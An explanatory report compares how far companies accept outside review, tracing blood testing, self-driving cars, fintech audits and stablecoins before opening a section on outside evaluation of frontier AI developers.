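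Many of the largest investments came from rich families with no special knowledge of blood testing. The Walton family, heirs to the Walmart fortune, put in about $150 million, the media owner Rupert Murdoch more than $120 million, and the DeVos and Cox families $100 million each. A manager of the DeVos family's investments testified at Holmes's trial that her firm had not hired outside experts to examine the technology and had worried that Holmes might shut it out of the deal if it probed too much. Holmes had given investors a favorable report with the drug company Pfizer's logo on it. She later admitted adding the logo herself, which investors could have discovered by calling Pfizer.

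Walgreens's own consultant asked to see Theranos's laboratory and compare its results with those of an ordinary one, but Theranos refused. Walgreens ignored the consultant's advice and went ahead with the deal, partly because its executives feared that Theranos would take the offer to their competitor CVS.

Most venture funds that specialize in health care did not invest in Theranos, and at least one declined after its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, failed to answer technical questions. But Partner Fund Management, a hedge fund with experience in health care, asked about the technology, invested $96 million and later sued, alleging that Theranos had lied to it. Investors who can't test a product themselves depend on the company's answers, whereas the FDA can demand the underlying data.

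A drug start-up would have found a fraud like Theranos's much harder to sustain, because its investors would have expected trial results before they paid for the next phase. Theranos sold its tests to the public before it had that kind of evidence, and pointed to the sales as a reason to invest. Because Theranos was a fraud, its case is little evidence of how an honest company would behave without a premarket review. Many laboratories validate their tests carefully even though the FDA doesn't require it.

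Reporters and government inspectors exposed the problems in 2015 and 2016, and Theranos threw out two years of results from its own machines. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. The FDA adopted a rule in 2024 that would have phased out the general exemption for laboratories' own tests, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in 2025.

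## Why do some self-driving car firms invite outside review and others not?

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve how a self-driving car drives before it carries passengers, whereas a new drug needs federal approval before it can be sold. Self-driving car companies therefore mostly decide for themselves whether to accept outside review. Waymo, which is owned mostly by Google's parent company Alphabet, brought in a testing company to review three of its safety programs. For most of a year, Tesla blacked out its description of every crash involving its robotaxis.

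### Who has to approve a driverless car?

Under self-certification, a carmaker in the United States declares that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards for things like brakes, lights and airbags, and then starts selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test the cars later, investigate defects and order recalls, but it has no standard for how well a computer drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the agency had begun work on one and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends. The US Department of Transportation again promised the first standards for the competence of automated vehicles in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (September 2026).

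In the European Union, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, a system called type approval. The maker sends vehicles and documents to a testing organization that the authority recognizes. Since 2022, EU rules have included a procedure for fully automated vehicles. The maker can't skip the tests, but the system is less independent than it sounds because the maker pays for them and can choose which country's authority to apply to.

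American states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and California is one of the strictest. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a company to test with a human safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A carmaker must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or territory without banning the company. To charge fares, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, as the commission's decision on Waymo explains (CPUC, 2026). According to a California State Assembly analysis, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver and six had permits to test without one. Texas required no such permits when Aurora and Tesla launched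 driverless services there in 2025, but it passed a law that year requiring state authorization.

Companies have less choice about reporting crashes. Since 2021, a federal order has required them to tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving automated driving. They can ask the agency to keep parts of a report confidential, so the government may know much more than the public.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

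California's new rules also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a company claims that its cars are safe enough for freeways. Part of its argument is that they stay out of construction zones, and its evidence might include simulations of thousands of cone arrangements, closed-track tests, and freeway miles with a human ready to take over. A reviewer could then ask whether any test included a lane closed only by a parked police car. Laying out the argument makes such gaps easier to find, but a company can still write a persuasive case for an unsafe car.

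UL 4600, a voluntary standard that Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, such as failing sensors, poor maintenance and people who behave unpredictably. It sets no passing score or required number of test miles. An independent assessor must check the case, but the assessor can be an employee sufficiently separate from the design team, so a company could follow UL 4600 without any outside evaluation.

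### Uber and Cruise call in reviewers after a crash

In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California said it needed. When the DMV revoked the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal crash investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software never determined that she was crossing the car's path. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it had no safety division.

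After an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing there, and Uber stopped its tests elsewhere for about nine months. It hired a law firm to review its safety culture, appointed outside safety advisers and put a second person back in the cars. In 2019 it published the framework for its safety case. In 2020 Uber agreed to hand its self-driving division to Aurora and invest $400 million in that company. Uber now offers rides in other companies' robotaxis, including Waymo's.

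Cruise had more money and much larger plans. General Motors bought it in 2016 and still owned about 79 percent of it in 2023, with other investors including Honda and Microsoft. GM lost about $1.9 billion on Cruise in 2022 and $2.7 billion in 2023. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $1 billion of revenue in 2025 and $50 billion a year by 2030. To meet those targets, Cruise had to open in many cities quickly, even though GM could afford to wait.

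On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that a careful human driver would probably have hit her too. But after stopping, the Cruise car misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have stayed stopped.

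By the time Cruise briefed officials the next day, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, but the staff at the initial briefings with state and federal regulators didn't mention it. They planned to show a full video and wait for questions, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging. According to Luu's detailed published notes on the episode, Cruise's safety and engineering staff also asked that day whether to take the fleet off the road, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

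The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the next day. The firm interviewed 88 people, collected more than 205,000 documents and wrote a report, which Cruise released (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead them.

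Cruise chose the reviewer and, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024), paid for the report. The reviewer did not interview any of the regulators who said Cruise had misled them, and it excluded the safety of the cars from its review. Exponent did study the car, but it had too little time to examine all the relevant software, and the published copy of its analysis has long redactions. Cruise deserves some credit for releasing such an embarrassing report in full, although a judge had already ordered it to submit a copy to the utilities commission.

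The law firm that Cruise hired found no proof of intent to mislead, but prosecutors later took a harsher view. Fortune (2024) reported in January that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, and that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle a state case that could bring a $1.5 million fine. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

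GM stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money Cruise would still need. Cruise's robotaxi service ended, and its engineers moved to driver assistance for GM's own cars.

### What Waymo's auditors checked

Waymo relied on Alphabet's money for its first decade and began taking outside investment in 2020. Its costs have since grown enough that it needs a lot of outside money. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed $5 billion in October (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). The lenders charged 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on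 revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Even if the entire loss were Waymo's, the $21 billion it raised that year would last about two and a half years at that rate.

Waymo has published the twelve criteria it uses to decide whether a system is ready for the road (Waymo, 2025) and a framework for writing a safety case, but it keeps its safety cases private. A Waymo spokesperson told The Verge that companies usually share safety cases with regulators because they contain sensitive information.

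Waymo has let outsiders look further. In 2024, as Waymo (2024) announced, the German testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed its program for working with police and firefighters. A year later, Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing two more programs:

- **The safety case program.** TÜV SÜD read the policies on how Waymo makes claims and gathers evidence, then interviewed staff to check that they followed them. It compared the program with an international standard and with guidance from an industry consortium.
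- **Remote assistance.** When a car is confused, it can ask a human for information. TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo trains these people and watched them at work for several days.

Waymo passed both audits. They were outside evaluations of how the company works, and the auditors looked beyond the paperwork. But they checked whether Waymo has a sound procedure for arguing that its cars are safe, which is a much narrower question than whether the cars are safe. Waymo also chose the auditor and announced the results itself, in a blog post of about a page.

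Its insurance study comes closer to the second question. The reinsurer Swiss Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, compared liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human baseline built from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Human Progress gives the counts:

| Type of claim | Waymo | Human drivers, expected over the same distance | Difference |
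|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% fewer |

Many human drivers have older cars without automatic braking, which could make Waymo look safer by comparison. Waymo (2024) reported that when Swiss Re compared its cars only with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

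Two injury claims is a small number, and neither had been settled at the time. But if Waymo's true rate were seven claims over that distance, there would be only about a 3 percent chance of seeing two or fewer, and seven would still be 73 percent below the human figure. Chance therefore can't explain most of the gap. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* described the work as an unpaid partnership between the two companies, and employees of both wrote the study. Swiss Re has a professional interest in getting accident rates right, which makes it a more convincing partner, but it did not work independently of Waymo.

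The study also counted only claims for damage or injury, so it would leave out a car that drives through a construction zone without causing either. Such incidents became Waymo's main problem in 2026. After several of its cars entered closed freeway lanes in May, Waymo paused freeway trips and recalled its fleet. Trips resumed, and in November three cars drove into another closure. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on November 11, until it shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo stressed that the construction-site incidents involved no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

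Two weeks later, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

An earlier software recall, meant to make Waymo's cars stop for school buses, may not have worked either. Chen (2026) described a federal inquiry into the 2025 recall in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. TÜV SÜD may have been right about Waymo's procedures, but its audits could not establish whether the cars stop for school buses.

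Investors don't seem to have been put off. *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reported in December that Waymo was in early talks to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $140 billion, 11 percent more than in February.

### Aurora explains itself and Tesla redacts

Aurora, which builds self-driving systems for trucks, went public in 2021. It lost $748 million in 2024 and had only a few million dollars in revenue in 2025, so it depends on investors continuing to buy its shares.

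In 2021 Aurora published the framework of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The framework divides this into claims that the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, improve continuously, resist misuse and come from a trustworthy company, and divides each of those into smaller claims. Outsiders can see what Aurora thinks it has to prove, but not most of the evidence. Aurora also set up a board of outside safety advisers and chose its members.

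Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which makes the trucks, although Aurora said this was not necessary for safety. Paccar had no power to withdraw a permit, but Aurora needed its trucks. By 2026, Aurora had extended its network west to Phoenix.

Tesla, which had more than $40 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, has been much less open. It launched robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, with human safety monitors in about a dozen cars. The robotaxis had 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Federal law required Tesla to report the crashes, but Electrek found that it was the only operator of automated cars to redact every crash description as confidential business information.

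In May 2026, Tesla released all 17 of the crash descriptions filed by then. Electrek, which had often criticized the company, concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. Some details were awkward for Tesla, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that in at least two cases an employee had been driving the car remotely. Still, Tesla probably looked worse while it was hiding the descriptions than after releasing them, as Grossman's model of silent sellers would predict.

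Tesla remains secretive about the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, the company still blacks out almost everything in its reports of crashes involving the system. NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry after finding numerous reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crash. Tesla does publish safety statistics, but Senator Markey's office (2026) complained in a June letter of serious statistical problems in them. Nobody outside the company has published an audit of its robotaxi program comparable to TÜV SÜD's work at Waymo.

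### Money, lawsuits or permits?

These differences have three plausible explanations. Companies with patient owners may be able to accept more scrutiny, companies that expect lawsuits may want to find flaws early, and companies that need a permit may want to keep officials' support.

| Company | Main source of money | Could a state stop it through a permit? | Outside review it arranged |
|---|---|---|---|
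| Uber | Its parent, later also outside investors | Not in Arizona, though the governor could suspend testing | Safety culture, after a death |
| Cruise | GM and outside investors | Yes, in California | Dealings with regulators and cause of the crash, after a serious injury |
| Waymo | Alphabet, later also outside investors and lenders | Yes, in California | Three safety programs, and an insurance study |
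| Aurora | Stock market | Not in Texas at launch | Safety advisers |
| Tesla | Car sales and stock market | Not in Texas at launch | No published audit of its robotaxis |

Patient funding fits Waymo's case but is a poor general explanation. Tesla had more than enough cash to wait for an audit, while Aurora explained its safety argument in public although it had hardly any revenue. Cruise hurried despite having a rich owner, GM. The growth that GM had promised its investors seems to have mattered more than how long GM could afford to wait. A rich owner can also withdraw funding while it still has plenty of cash, as GM did when it decided to stop spending on Cruise.

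Aurora may have been open because it needed investors and so had more to gain from reassuring them. Its shareholders had almost no sales to judge it by, so publishing a safety case, an argument that its trucks were safe, helped Aurora more than it would have helped Tesla, whose shareholders could look at millions of cars sold. However, Aurora is only one company, and its founders may simply have believed in safety cases.

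The risk of lawsuits can't easily explain why Waymo, Cruise and Tesla's robotaxi business behaved differently, because all three face it. A company that removes the human driver can't blame one for a crash, so it should want to find flaws before they come up in court. Payouts are also often small. Cruise reportedly paid the injured pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, less than it lost in an average two days in 2023.

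Liability can also make a company more secretive, because people suing it can use a frank outside report. Tesla fits this pattern fairly well. It has released descriptions of its robotaxi crashes but still withholds descriptions of crashes in customers' cars, where it can argue that the driver was responsible. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a death involving its driver-assistance system, so it has good reason to worry about what is put in writing. Cruise got similar protection by choosing a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to write its report. Every page is labeled with a claim of attorney-client privilege, which generally lets a client keep legal advice out of court unless the client chooses to release it.

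Permits explain more of the difference between firms than any other factor. A suspended permit immediately stops a company from earning money, whereas a lawsuit may take years. Cruise hired outside investigators three weeks after the crash and one day after it lost its permits. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo responded to California's order by pausing freeway trips in every market, including those where the DMV has no authority.

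The threat of losing its permit did not make Cruise candid at first. The DMV asked it to halve its fleet in August 2023, after a collision with a fire truck, yet two months later Cruise failed to mention that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. A company that needs a permit also focuses on whatever the regulator is angry about. The DMV accused Cruise of concealment, so Cruise's lawyers investigated concealment, and a much smaller review examined whether the cars were safe enough.

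Permits also don't explain why Waymo and Aurora invited outside review without having had a disaster of their own. California did not order Waymo's audits, and Texas did not ask Aurora for a safety case. Both companies had seen a competitor's crash damage the whole industry, and both wanted regulators to base rules on safety cases, which they already knew how to write. These motives are hard to separate with only five companies, especially because the two that lost permission to drive also had cars that had just hurt or killed someone.

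Uber's move to Arizona is a reason to be wary of relying on permits at all. California could withdraw Uber's right to test on its roads, but Uber only had to truck its cars to Arizona to keep testing.

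## Why are audits routine for fintech start-ups?

A financial technology (fintech) start-up needs the card networks to take card payments and, unless it gets its own banking license, a bank to hold deposits. Its first big customers may also refuse to hand over any data until an accountant has looked at its security. It can't avoid these requirements by moving to another state, as Uber did when California revoked its cars' registrations. So although many fintechs spend venture money quickly and race their competitors much as AI developers do, they treat outside checks as a routine part of business.

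### Card networks and PCI DSS

When a shopper pays by card, a bank that works for the shop, called the acquirer, collects the money through a network such as Visa. If thieves copy card numbers from one careless shop, banks across the network can lose money. So in 2004 the big card companies agreed on a common set of security rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). For example, a company that stores card numbers must make them unreadable to thieves and limit which employees can see them.

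The networks enforce these rules through the acquirer. Visa may charge the acquirer when a merchant breaks them, and the acquirer's contract usually lets it recover the money from the merchant. The acquirer can also stop processing the merchant's card payments, which would close most online shops.

The amount of proof a company must provide depends mainly on its size. According to ZenGRC, a merchant reaches Level 1, the strictest level, if it handles more than 6 million Visa, Mastercard or Discover transactions a year, or if it has already lost card data in an attack. Level 1 merchants need a detailed Report on Compliance every year, while smaller merchants can mostly fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The rules are stricter for start-ups that process payments for other companies, because Visa requires every such service provider to validate its compliance. The company under review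 pays for the assessment.

Even a full report doesn't always involve an outsider. BSI notes that, depending on the card brand, a trained employee or the company's internal audit team may complete it instead of an independent assessor.

Companies can also pass an audit and still be insecure. Heartland Payment Systems, a large American card processor, passed its assessment in 2008, the same year hackers were stealing data on as many as 130 million cards from its network. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant processors, and Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

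Visa may waive its charges after a breach if a forensic investigation finds no evidence that the company was breaking the rules at the time. A company that persuaded its assessor without following the rules can't count on a waiver, so companies have some reason to fix their security as well as pass the assessment.

### Business customers and SOC 2

A company that buys payroll software has to trust the seller with its employees' bank details, but it can't inspect every supplier itself. For a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, one accounting firm does the inspection for all of a supplier's customers, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Pierce (2026), drawing on experience as a SOC 2 auditor, writes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that buyers ask most online software companies for the report during the sales process.

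There are two types of report. Suppose a start-up has a rule to cut off a departing employee's access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule is suitable and in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might take 25 people who left over the past six months and check when each lost access.

Every SOC 2 examination covers security, but Baker Tilly explains that managers choose whether to add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality or privacy. The accountant's opinion may list failures, so a customer has to read it to learn much. It covers only the controls that protect data and systems, so an AI developer can have a SOC 2 report with no failures even if nobody has tested whether its model helps people build weapons.

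The start-up pays the auditor, and it loses sales if it refuses to be audited. Inc. reports that compliance with standards like SOC 2 can decide whether a company wins a contract with a large business or government. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Scytale, which sells compliance services, drove an LED truck around New York's Tech Week to warn start-ups about lost deals. Scytale profits from this fear, but a simple calculation supports buying the audit. If the audit costs $15,000 in fees and $10,000 of engineers' time, and wins one contract that brings in $100,000 of profit, then B is four times F in the decision rule given earlier. D is close to zero because the start-up can keep selling to other customers during the audit, and H is small because it can fix most problems and get a new report.

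A start-up with two months of cash left therefore has much the same reason to agree to an audit as one with two years, and it may need the contract more.

### Compliance reports in a few days

If customers only want to see that a report exists, start-ups will tend to buy the cheapest and fastest one. Delve, a venture-backed company founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to get start-ups through compliance in days instead of weeks or months. It told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* puts Delve's prices as low as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that could include a Type 2 report and certification to other standards.

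*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published anonymously in March 2026, alleges that the company Delve produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without proper testing. The allegations rely on documents that leaked in late 2025. According to Cyber Matters, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document with a different company name, down to the grammatical mistakes. None of the 259 Type 2 reports recorded a security incident. If each company had even a 2 percent chance of an incident worth recording, the chance that none of them had one would be only about 1 in 190.

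Nobody has proved the allegations in court. Captain Compliance describes the leaked files as drafts, so some of the identical wording may have come from a template, and a small start-up may report no incidents because it doesn't notice them. But the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page carried a notice that the institute was looking into allegations about a compliance vendor, which it did not name, and Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up program that had backed it. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* reported that affected customers needed to redo their certifications. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be legally liable.

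The businesses that received these reports also deserve some criticism. Each probably saw only one or two, so they couldn't have noticed the duplication. But a Type 2 report is meant to cover months of operation, so they should have questioned a supplier that promised compliance in days. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Blake Oliver concluded that SOC 2 had become "a checkbox exercise".

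### Partner banks and the missing Synapse money

Many companies that offer accounts and debit cards through an app are not banks. They find the customers, and a licensed partner bank holds the money. Small banks like these partnerships because they bring in deposits and fees.

American regulators mostly supervise a fintech app's partner bank and expect the bank to supervise the app. Three federal agencies issued joint guidance on this in 2023. Its main point, according to JD Supra, is that a partnership does not reduce the bank's own responsibility. American Banker's *FDIC, Fed, OCC finalize guidance for banks' third-party partnerships* explains that the guidance covers how a bank should assess a partner, negotiate the contract and monitor the partner afterward. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, as Patomak's *Federal Banking Regulators Release Final Guidance on Third-Party Risk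 Management* points out, but examiners can still fault a bank for unsafe practices.

The bank's staff or consultants typically review the fintech's finances, data security and controls against money laundering, and they may also ask for a SOC 2 report. The bank pays for its reviewers, although it can recover the cost through its fees, and the fintech pays to prepare the documents. If the fintech refuses the review, it has to find another bank or stop offering accounts.

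This looks like the strictest of the three arrangements, because the gatekeeper is itself supervised. It still failed badly in the case of Synapse, which Fortune (2025) describes as a start-up that connected apps such as Yotta with federally insured banks. The banks held much of the customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the ledger of how much belonged to each person.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and a planned sale fell through less than three weeks later. Banking Dive reported that more than 100,000 customers then lost access to their accounts. According to Wang (2024), Synapse's records showed that customers were owed $265 million, but its four partner banks held only about $180 million, a shortfall of $85 million, or almost a third. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, later put the shortfall at between $65 million and $95 million, according to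 *The future of banking-as-a-service fintech companies* (Reynolds Center for Business Journalism, 2025). Federal deposit insurance didn't cover the loss, because it pays out when a bank fails and none of these banks had failed.

The partner banks hadn't noticed that the cash in the pooled accounts didn't match the ledger. Synapse's records were inconsistent with the movements of money, and it had made large transfers between banks without clearly recording whose money it was moving (PYMNTS's account of the trustee's findings, *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*). One of the banks, Lineage, admitted that neither the banks nor the trustee clearly understood how much was missing or why. If the banks had regularly compared their combined cash with a reliable list of customers' balances, they would have seen the gap while Synapse was still operating and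 could explain it.

Synapse's customers also had money in ordinary deposit accounts at some of the same banks, and as of the July 2024 report, the trustee knew of no reported shortfall in those accounts (Cravath, 2024). The trouble was in the pooled accounts, where the banks depended on Synapse to tell them who owned what.

Nobody has fully explained the loss. The bankruptcy estate couldn't afford a forensic accountant (PYMNTS, *Synapse Hearing Highlights Frustration With Banking-as-a-Service Complexities*, 2024) and eventually stopped trying to reconcile the records (PYMNTS, *Frozen Funds Still Unresolved as Synapse Bankruptcy Nears Conclusion*). Synapse's founder, Sankaet Pathak, blames the bankruptcy on Evolve, another partner bank, which he says poached Synapse's largest customer. By January 2025 the banks had paid out the great majority of the money they held, according to the trustee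 (Cravath, 2025), but this didn't help customers whose money was missing.

The Federal Reserve had already found in 2023 that Evolve managed the risks of its fintech partnerships poorly, but it didn't announce an enforcement order until June 2024, after customers had lost access to their money. Evolve was supposed to be checking Synapse, and the regulator was checking Evolve, but the apps' customers couldn't see either check.

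### What FTX's auditors and investors left out

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, had fewer gatekeepers than a fintech that needs an American partner bank. It raised more than $1.8 billion from investors, who valued it at $32 billion in early 2022. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their money, but about $8 billion was missing. FTX had let Alameda Research, a trading firm that its founder Sam Bankman-Fried also owned, spend customers' deposits.

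Prager Metis audited FTX's main exchange and Armanino audited its American affiliate, and both firms approved the 2021 accounts. They examined yearly financial statements but weren't hired to give an opinion on whether FTX's internal controls worked. The chief executive who took over in bankruptcy knew of no audit of Alameda. The Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Prager Metis of failing to understand the risk that Alameda posed to FTX, and the firm paid to settle the case.

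Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, spent about eight months examining FTX, including its audited accounts, before investing $275 million. Matt Huang, whose firm Paradigm invested $278 million, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that he had worried about FTX's lack of a proper board. Bankman-Fried resisted putting investors on the board, and Paradigm invested anyway. Either firm could have made its investment conditional on an audit of Alameda or on proof that FTX still held its customers' deposits, but neither did.

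FTX appeared profitable and had plenty of other investors, so anyone who insisted on an awkward condition risked losing the deal. Theranos's investors had also worried about losing theirs.

### Wirecard had a top auditor and a stock market listing

The German payments firm Wirecard was an established public company when it collapsed in June 2020. It had joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018, and EY, one of the world's four biggest accounting firms, had approved its accounts for about a decade. Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

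Wirecard had said that trustees held the money for it in Asian banks. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard, and didn't ask the bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money. Asking the bank is a standard audit step and takes little more than a letter. German authorities later fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed audit clients for two years.

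A different audit did help to expose the fraud. After the Financial Times published evidence of fake customers, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it couldn't verify much of the business Wirecard claimed to do through partners, because it hadn't received the necessary evidence. KPMG was investigating a specific accusation, whereas EY had been checking a whole set of accounts and assuming the documents were probably genuine.

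### How stablecoin issuers came to accept examinations

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The issuer can keep that promise to every holder only if it has enough reserves, so holders want to know that an issuer with $10 billion of coins outstanding has $10 billion in cash and safe investments.

At first, issuers mostly chose how to prove this. Many paid an accounting firm for an attestation, which compares the reserves with the number of coins on a particular date. The case of Tether, the largest issuer, showed how little a check on a single date can prove. In September 2017, an accounting firm found that Tether had about $443 million, enough to back its coins. New York's attorney general later found that a related company, the exchange Bitfinex, had moved $382 million into Tether's account that same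 day. In 2021, Tether was also fined $41 million over false claims about its reserves (Garcia, 2026).

A full audit goes much further, covering the company's debts, income and cash flows over a whole year. According to Stephanie's *Tether taps KPMG for first full USDT audit ahead of US push*, Tether published regular attestations from 2022 but went without a full audit until 2026. By then it wanted to raise as much as $20 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Tether’s Landmark Fundraise on Hold as Crypto Giant Seeks Audit* (2026) reported in March that the plan was on hold until the audit was done. Prospective investors had been pressing for more openness, although some were prepared to invest without the audit.

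This is fairly good evidence that raising money can push a company toward outside scrutiny, though Tether was also considering expanding into the United States, where a new law was about to require more scrutiny. *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026) reported that KPMG approved the 2025 accounts in August 2026. Tether published neither the accounts nor the auditor's opinion letter, according to The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements*. Tether can still show these documents privately to investors considering a large stake, but coin holders have to rely on the company's description of them.

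The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, requires outside checks of companies that issue payment stablecoins in the United States. These companies must hold reserves in cash, short-term Treasury bills and similarly safe assets. Each issuer must publish a monthly report of its coins and reserves, according to the Center for Audit Quality. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the report, and an outside accounting firm must examine it. Issuers with more than $50 billion of coins also need audited annual accounts (Forvis Mazars, 2025).

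These duties haven't started yet. The law takes effect on January 18, 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a final rule in October 2026 that takes effect the same day (Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026)). The Federal Reserve had only just proposed its own version (Law360's *Fed Pitches Stablecoin Issuer Rules In Latest Genius Act Push*). New York has required monthly examinations since 2022 for the dollar-backed coins it supervises.

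The monthly examination will still be a snapshot. Under the proposal from the Comptroller's office, described in Dechert's *GENIUS Act*, an issuer reports its figures as of noon on the last day of each month and has until the end of the following month to publish them. An issuer could in principle borrow money for the day, as Tether effectively did in 2017, but it would have to do so every month, and its executives would risk prosecution. Thomson Reuters, summarizing another regulator's proposal, stresses that a false certification would be a crime.

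### Real scrutiny or minimum compliance?

Gatekeepers such as banks made outside checks routine in fintech, but mostly at the minimum level they would accept. A start-up that wants to sell software to a bank will get a SOC 2 report whether or not its investors are patient, but it has little reason to buy a more thorough one than the bank demands.

How much the gatekeeper demands seems to depend on what it loses if the check is wrong. An acquirer may have to pay when a merchant leaks card numbers, so it has reason to care whether the merchant is actually secure. A manager who buys software may need the report mainly to show that she asked for one. Synapse's partner banks were officially responsible for their partnerships, but they earned money as the apps grew, and customers were left without their savings when the ledger turned out to be wrong.

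Even minimum compliance has some value, because a start-up that turns on two-step logins only to satisfy an auditor is still harder to rob. But minimum checks catch carelessness much better than lies, and most of the large losses here involved records that nobody with the power to turn the company down had asked to see, such as Alameda's accounts or a letter from Wirecard's bank in Singapore.

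## How much outside evaluation do frontier AI developers accept?

Frontier AI developers can usually release a model even if they refuse outside testing, so testers depend on invitations. A fintech start-up, by contrast, may lose its partner bank or biggest customer if it refuses an audit. Between 2023 and 2026, the most open AI developers went from giving outsiders temporary access to an unreleased model to giving some of them desks and access to internal tools. The developers still control much of what these outsiders may publish and can ignore their findings.

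### From borrowed models to internal documents

In the first half of 2023, a small group called ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. The group, now a nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), later stressed that these tests were informal pilots and that nobody should call either model audited. For about a year afterward, METR seems to have had no special access to unreleased models. In early 2024 Google let several outside groups test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for a number of weeks and turn its safety filters down or off, and it paid them for their time.

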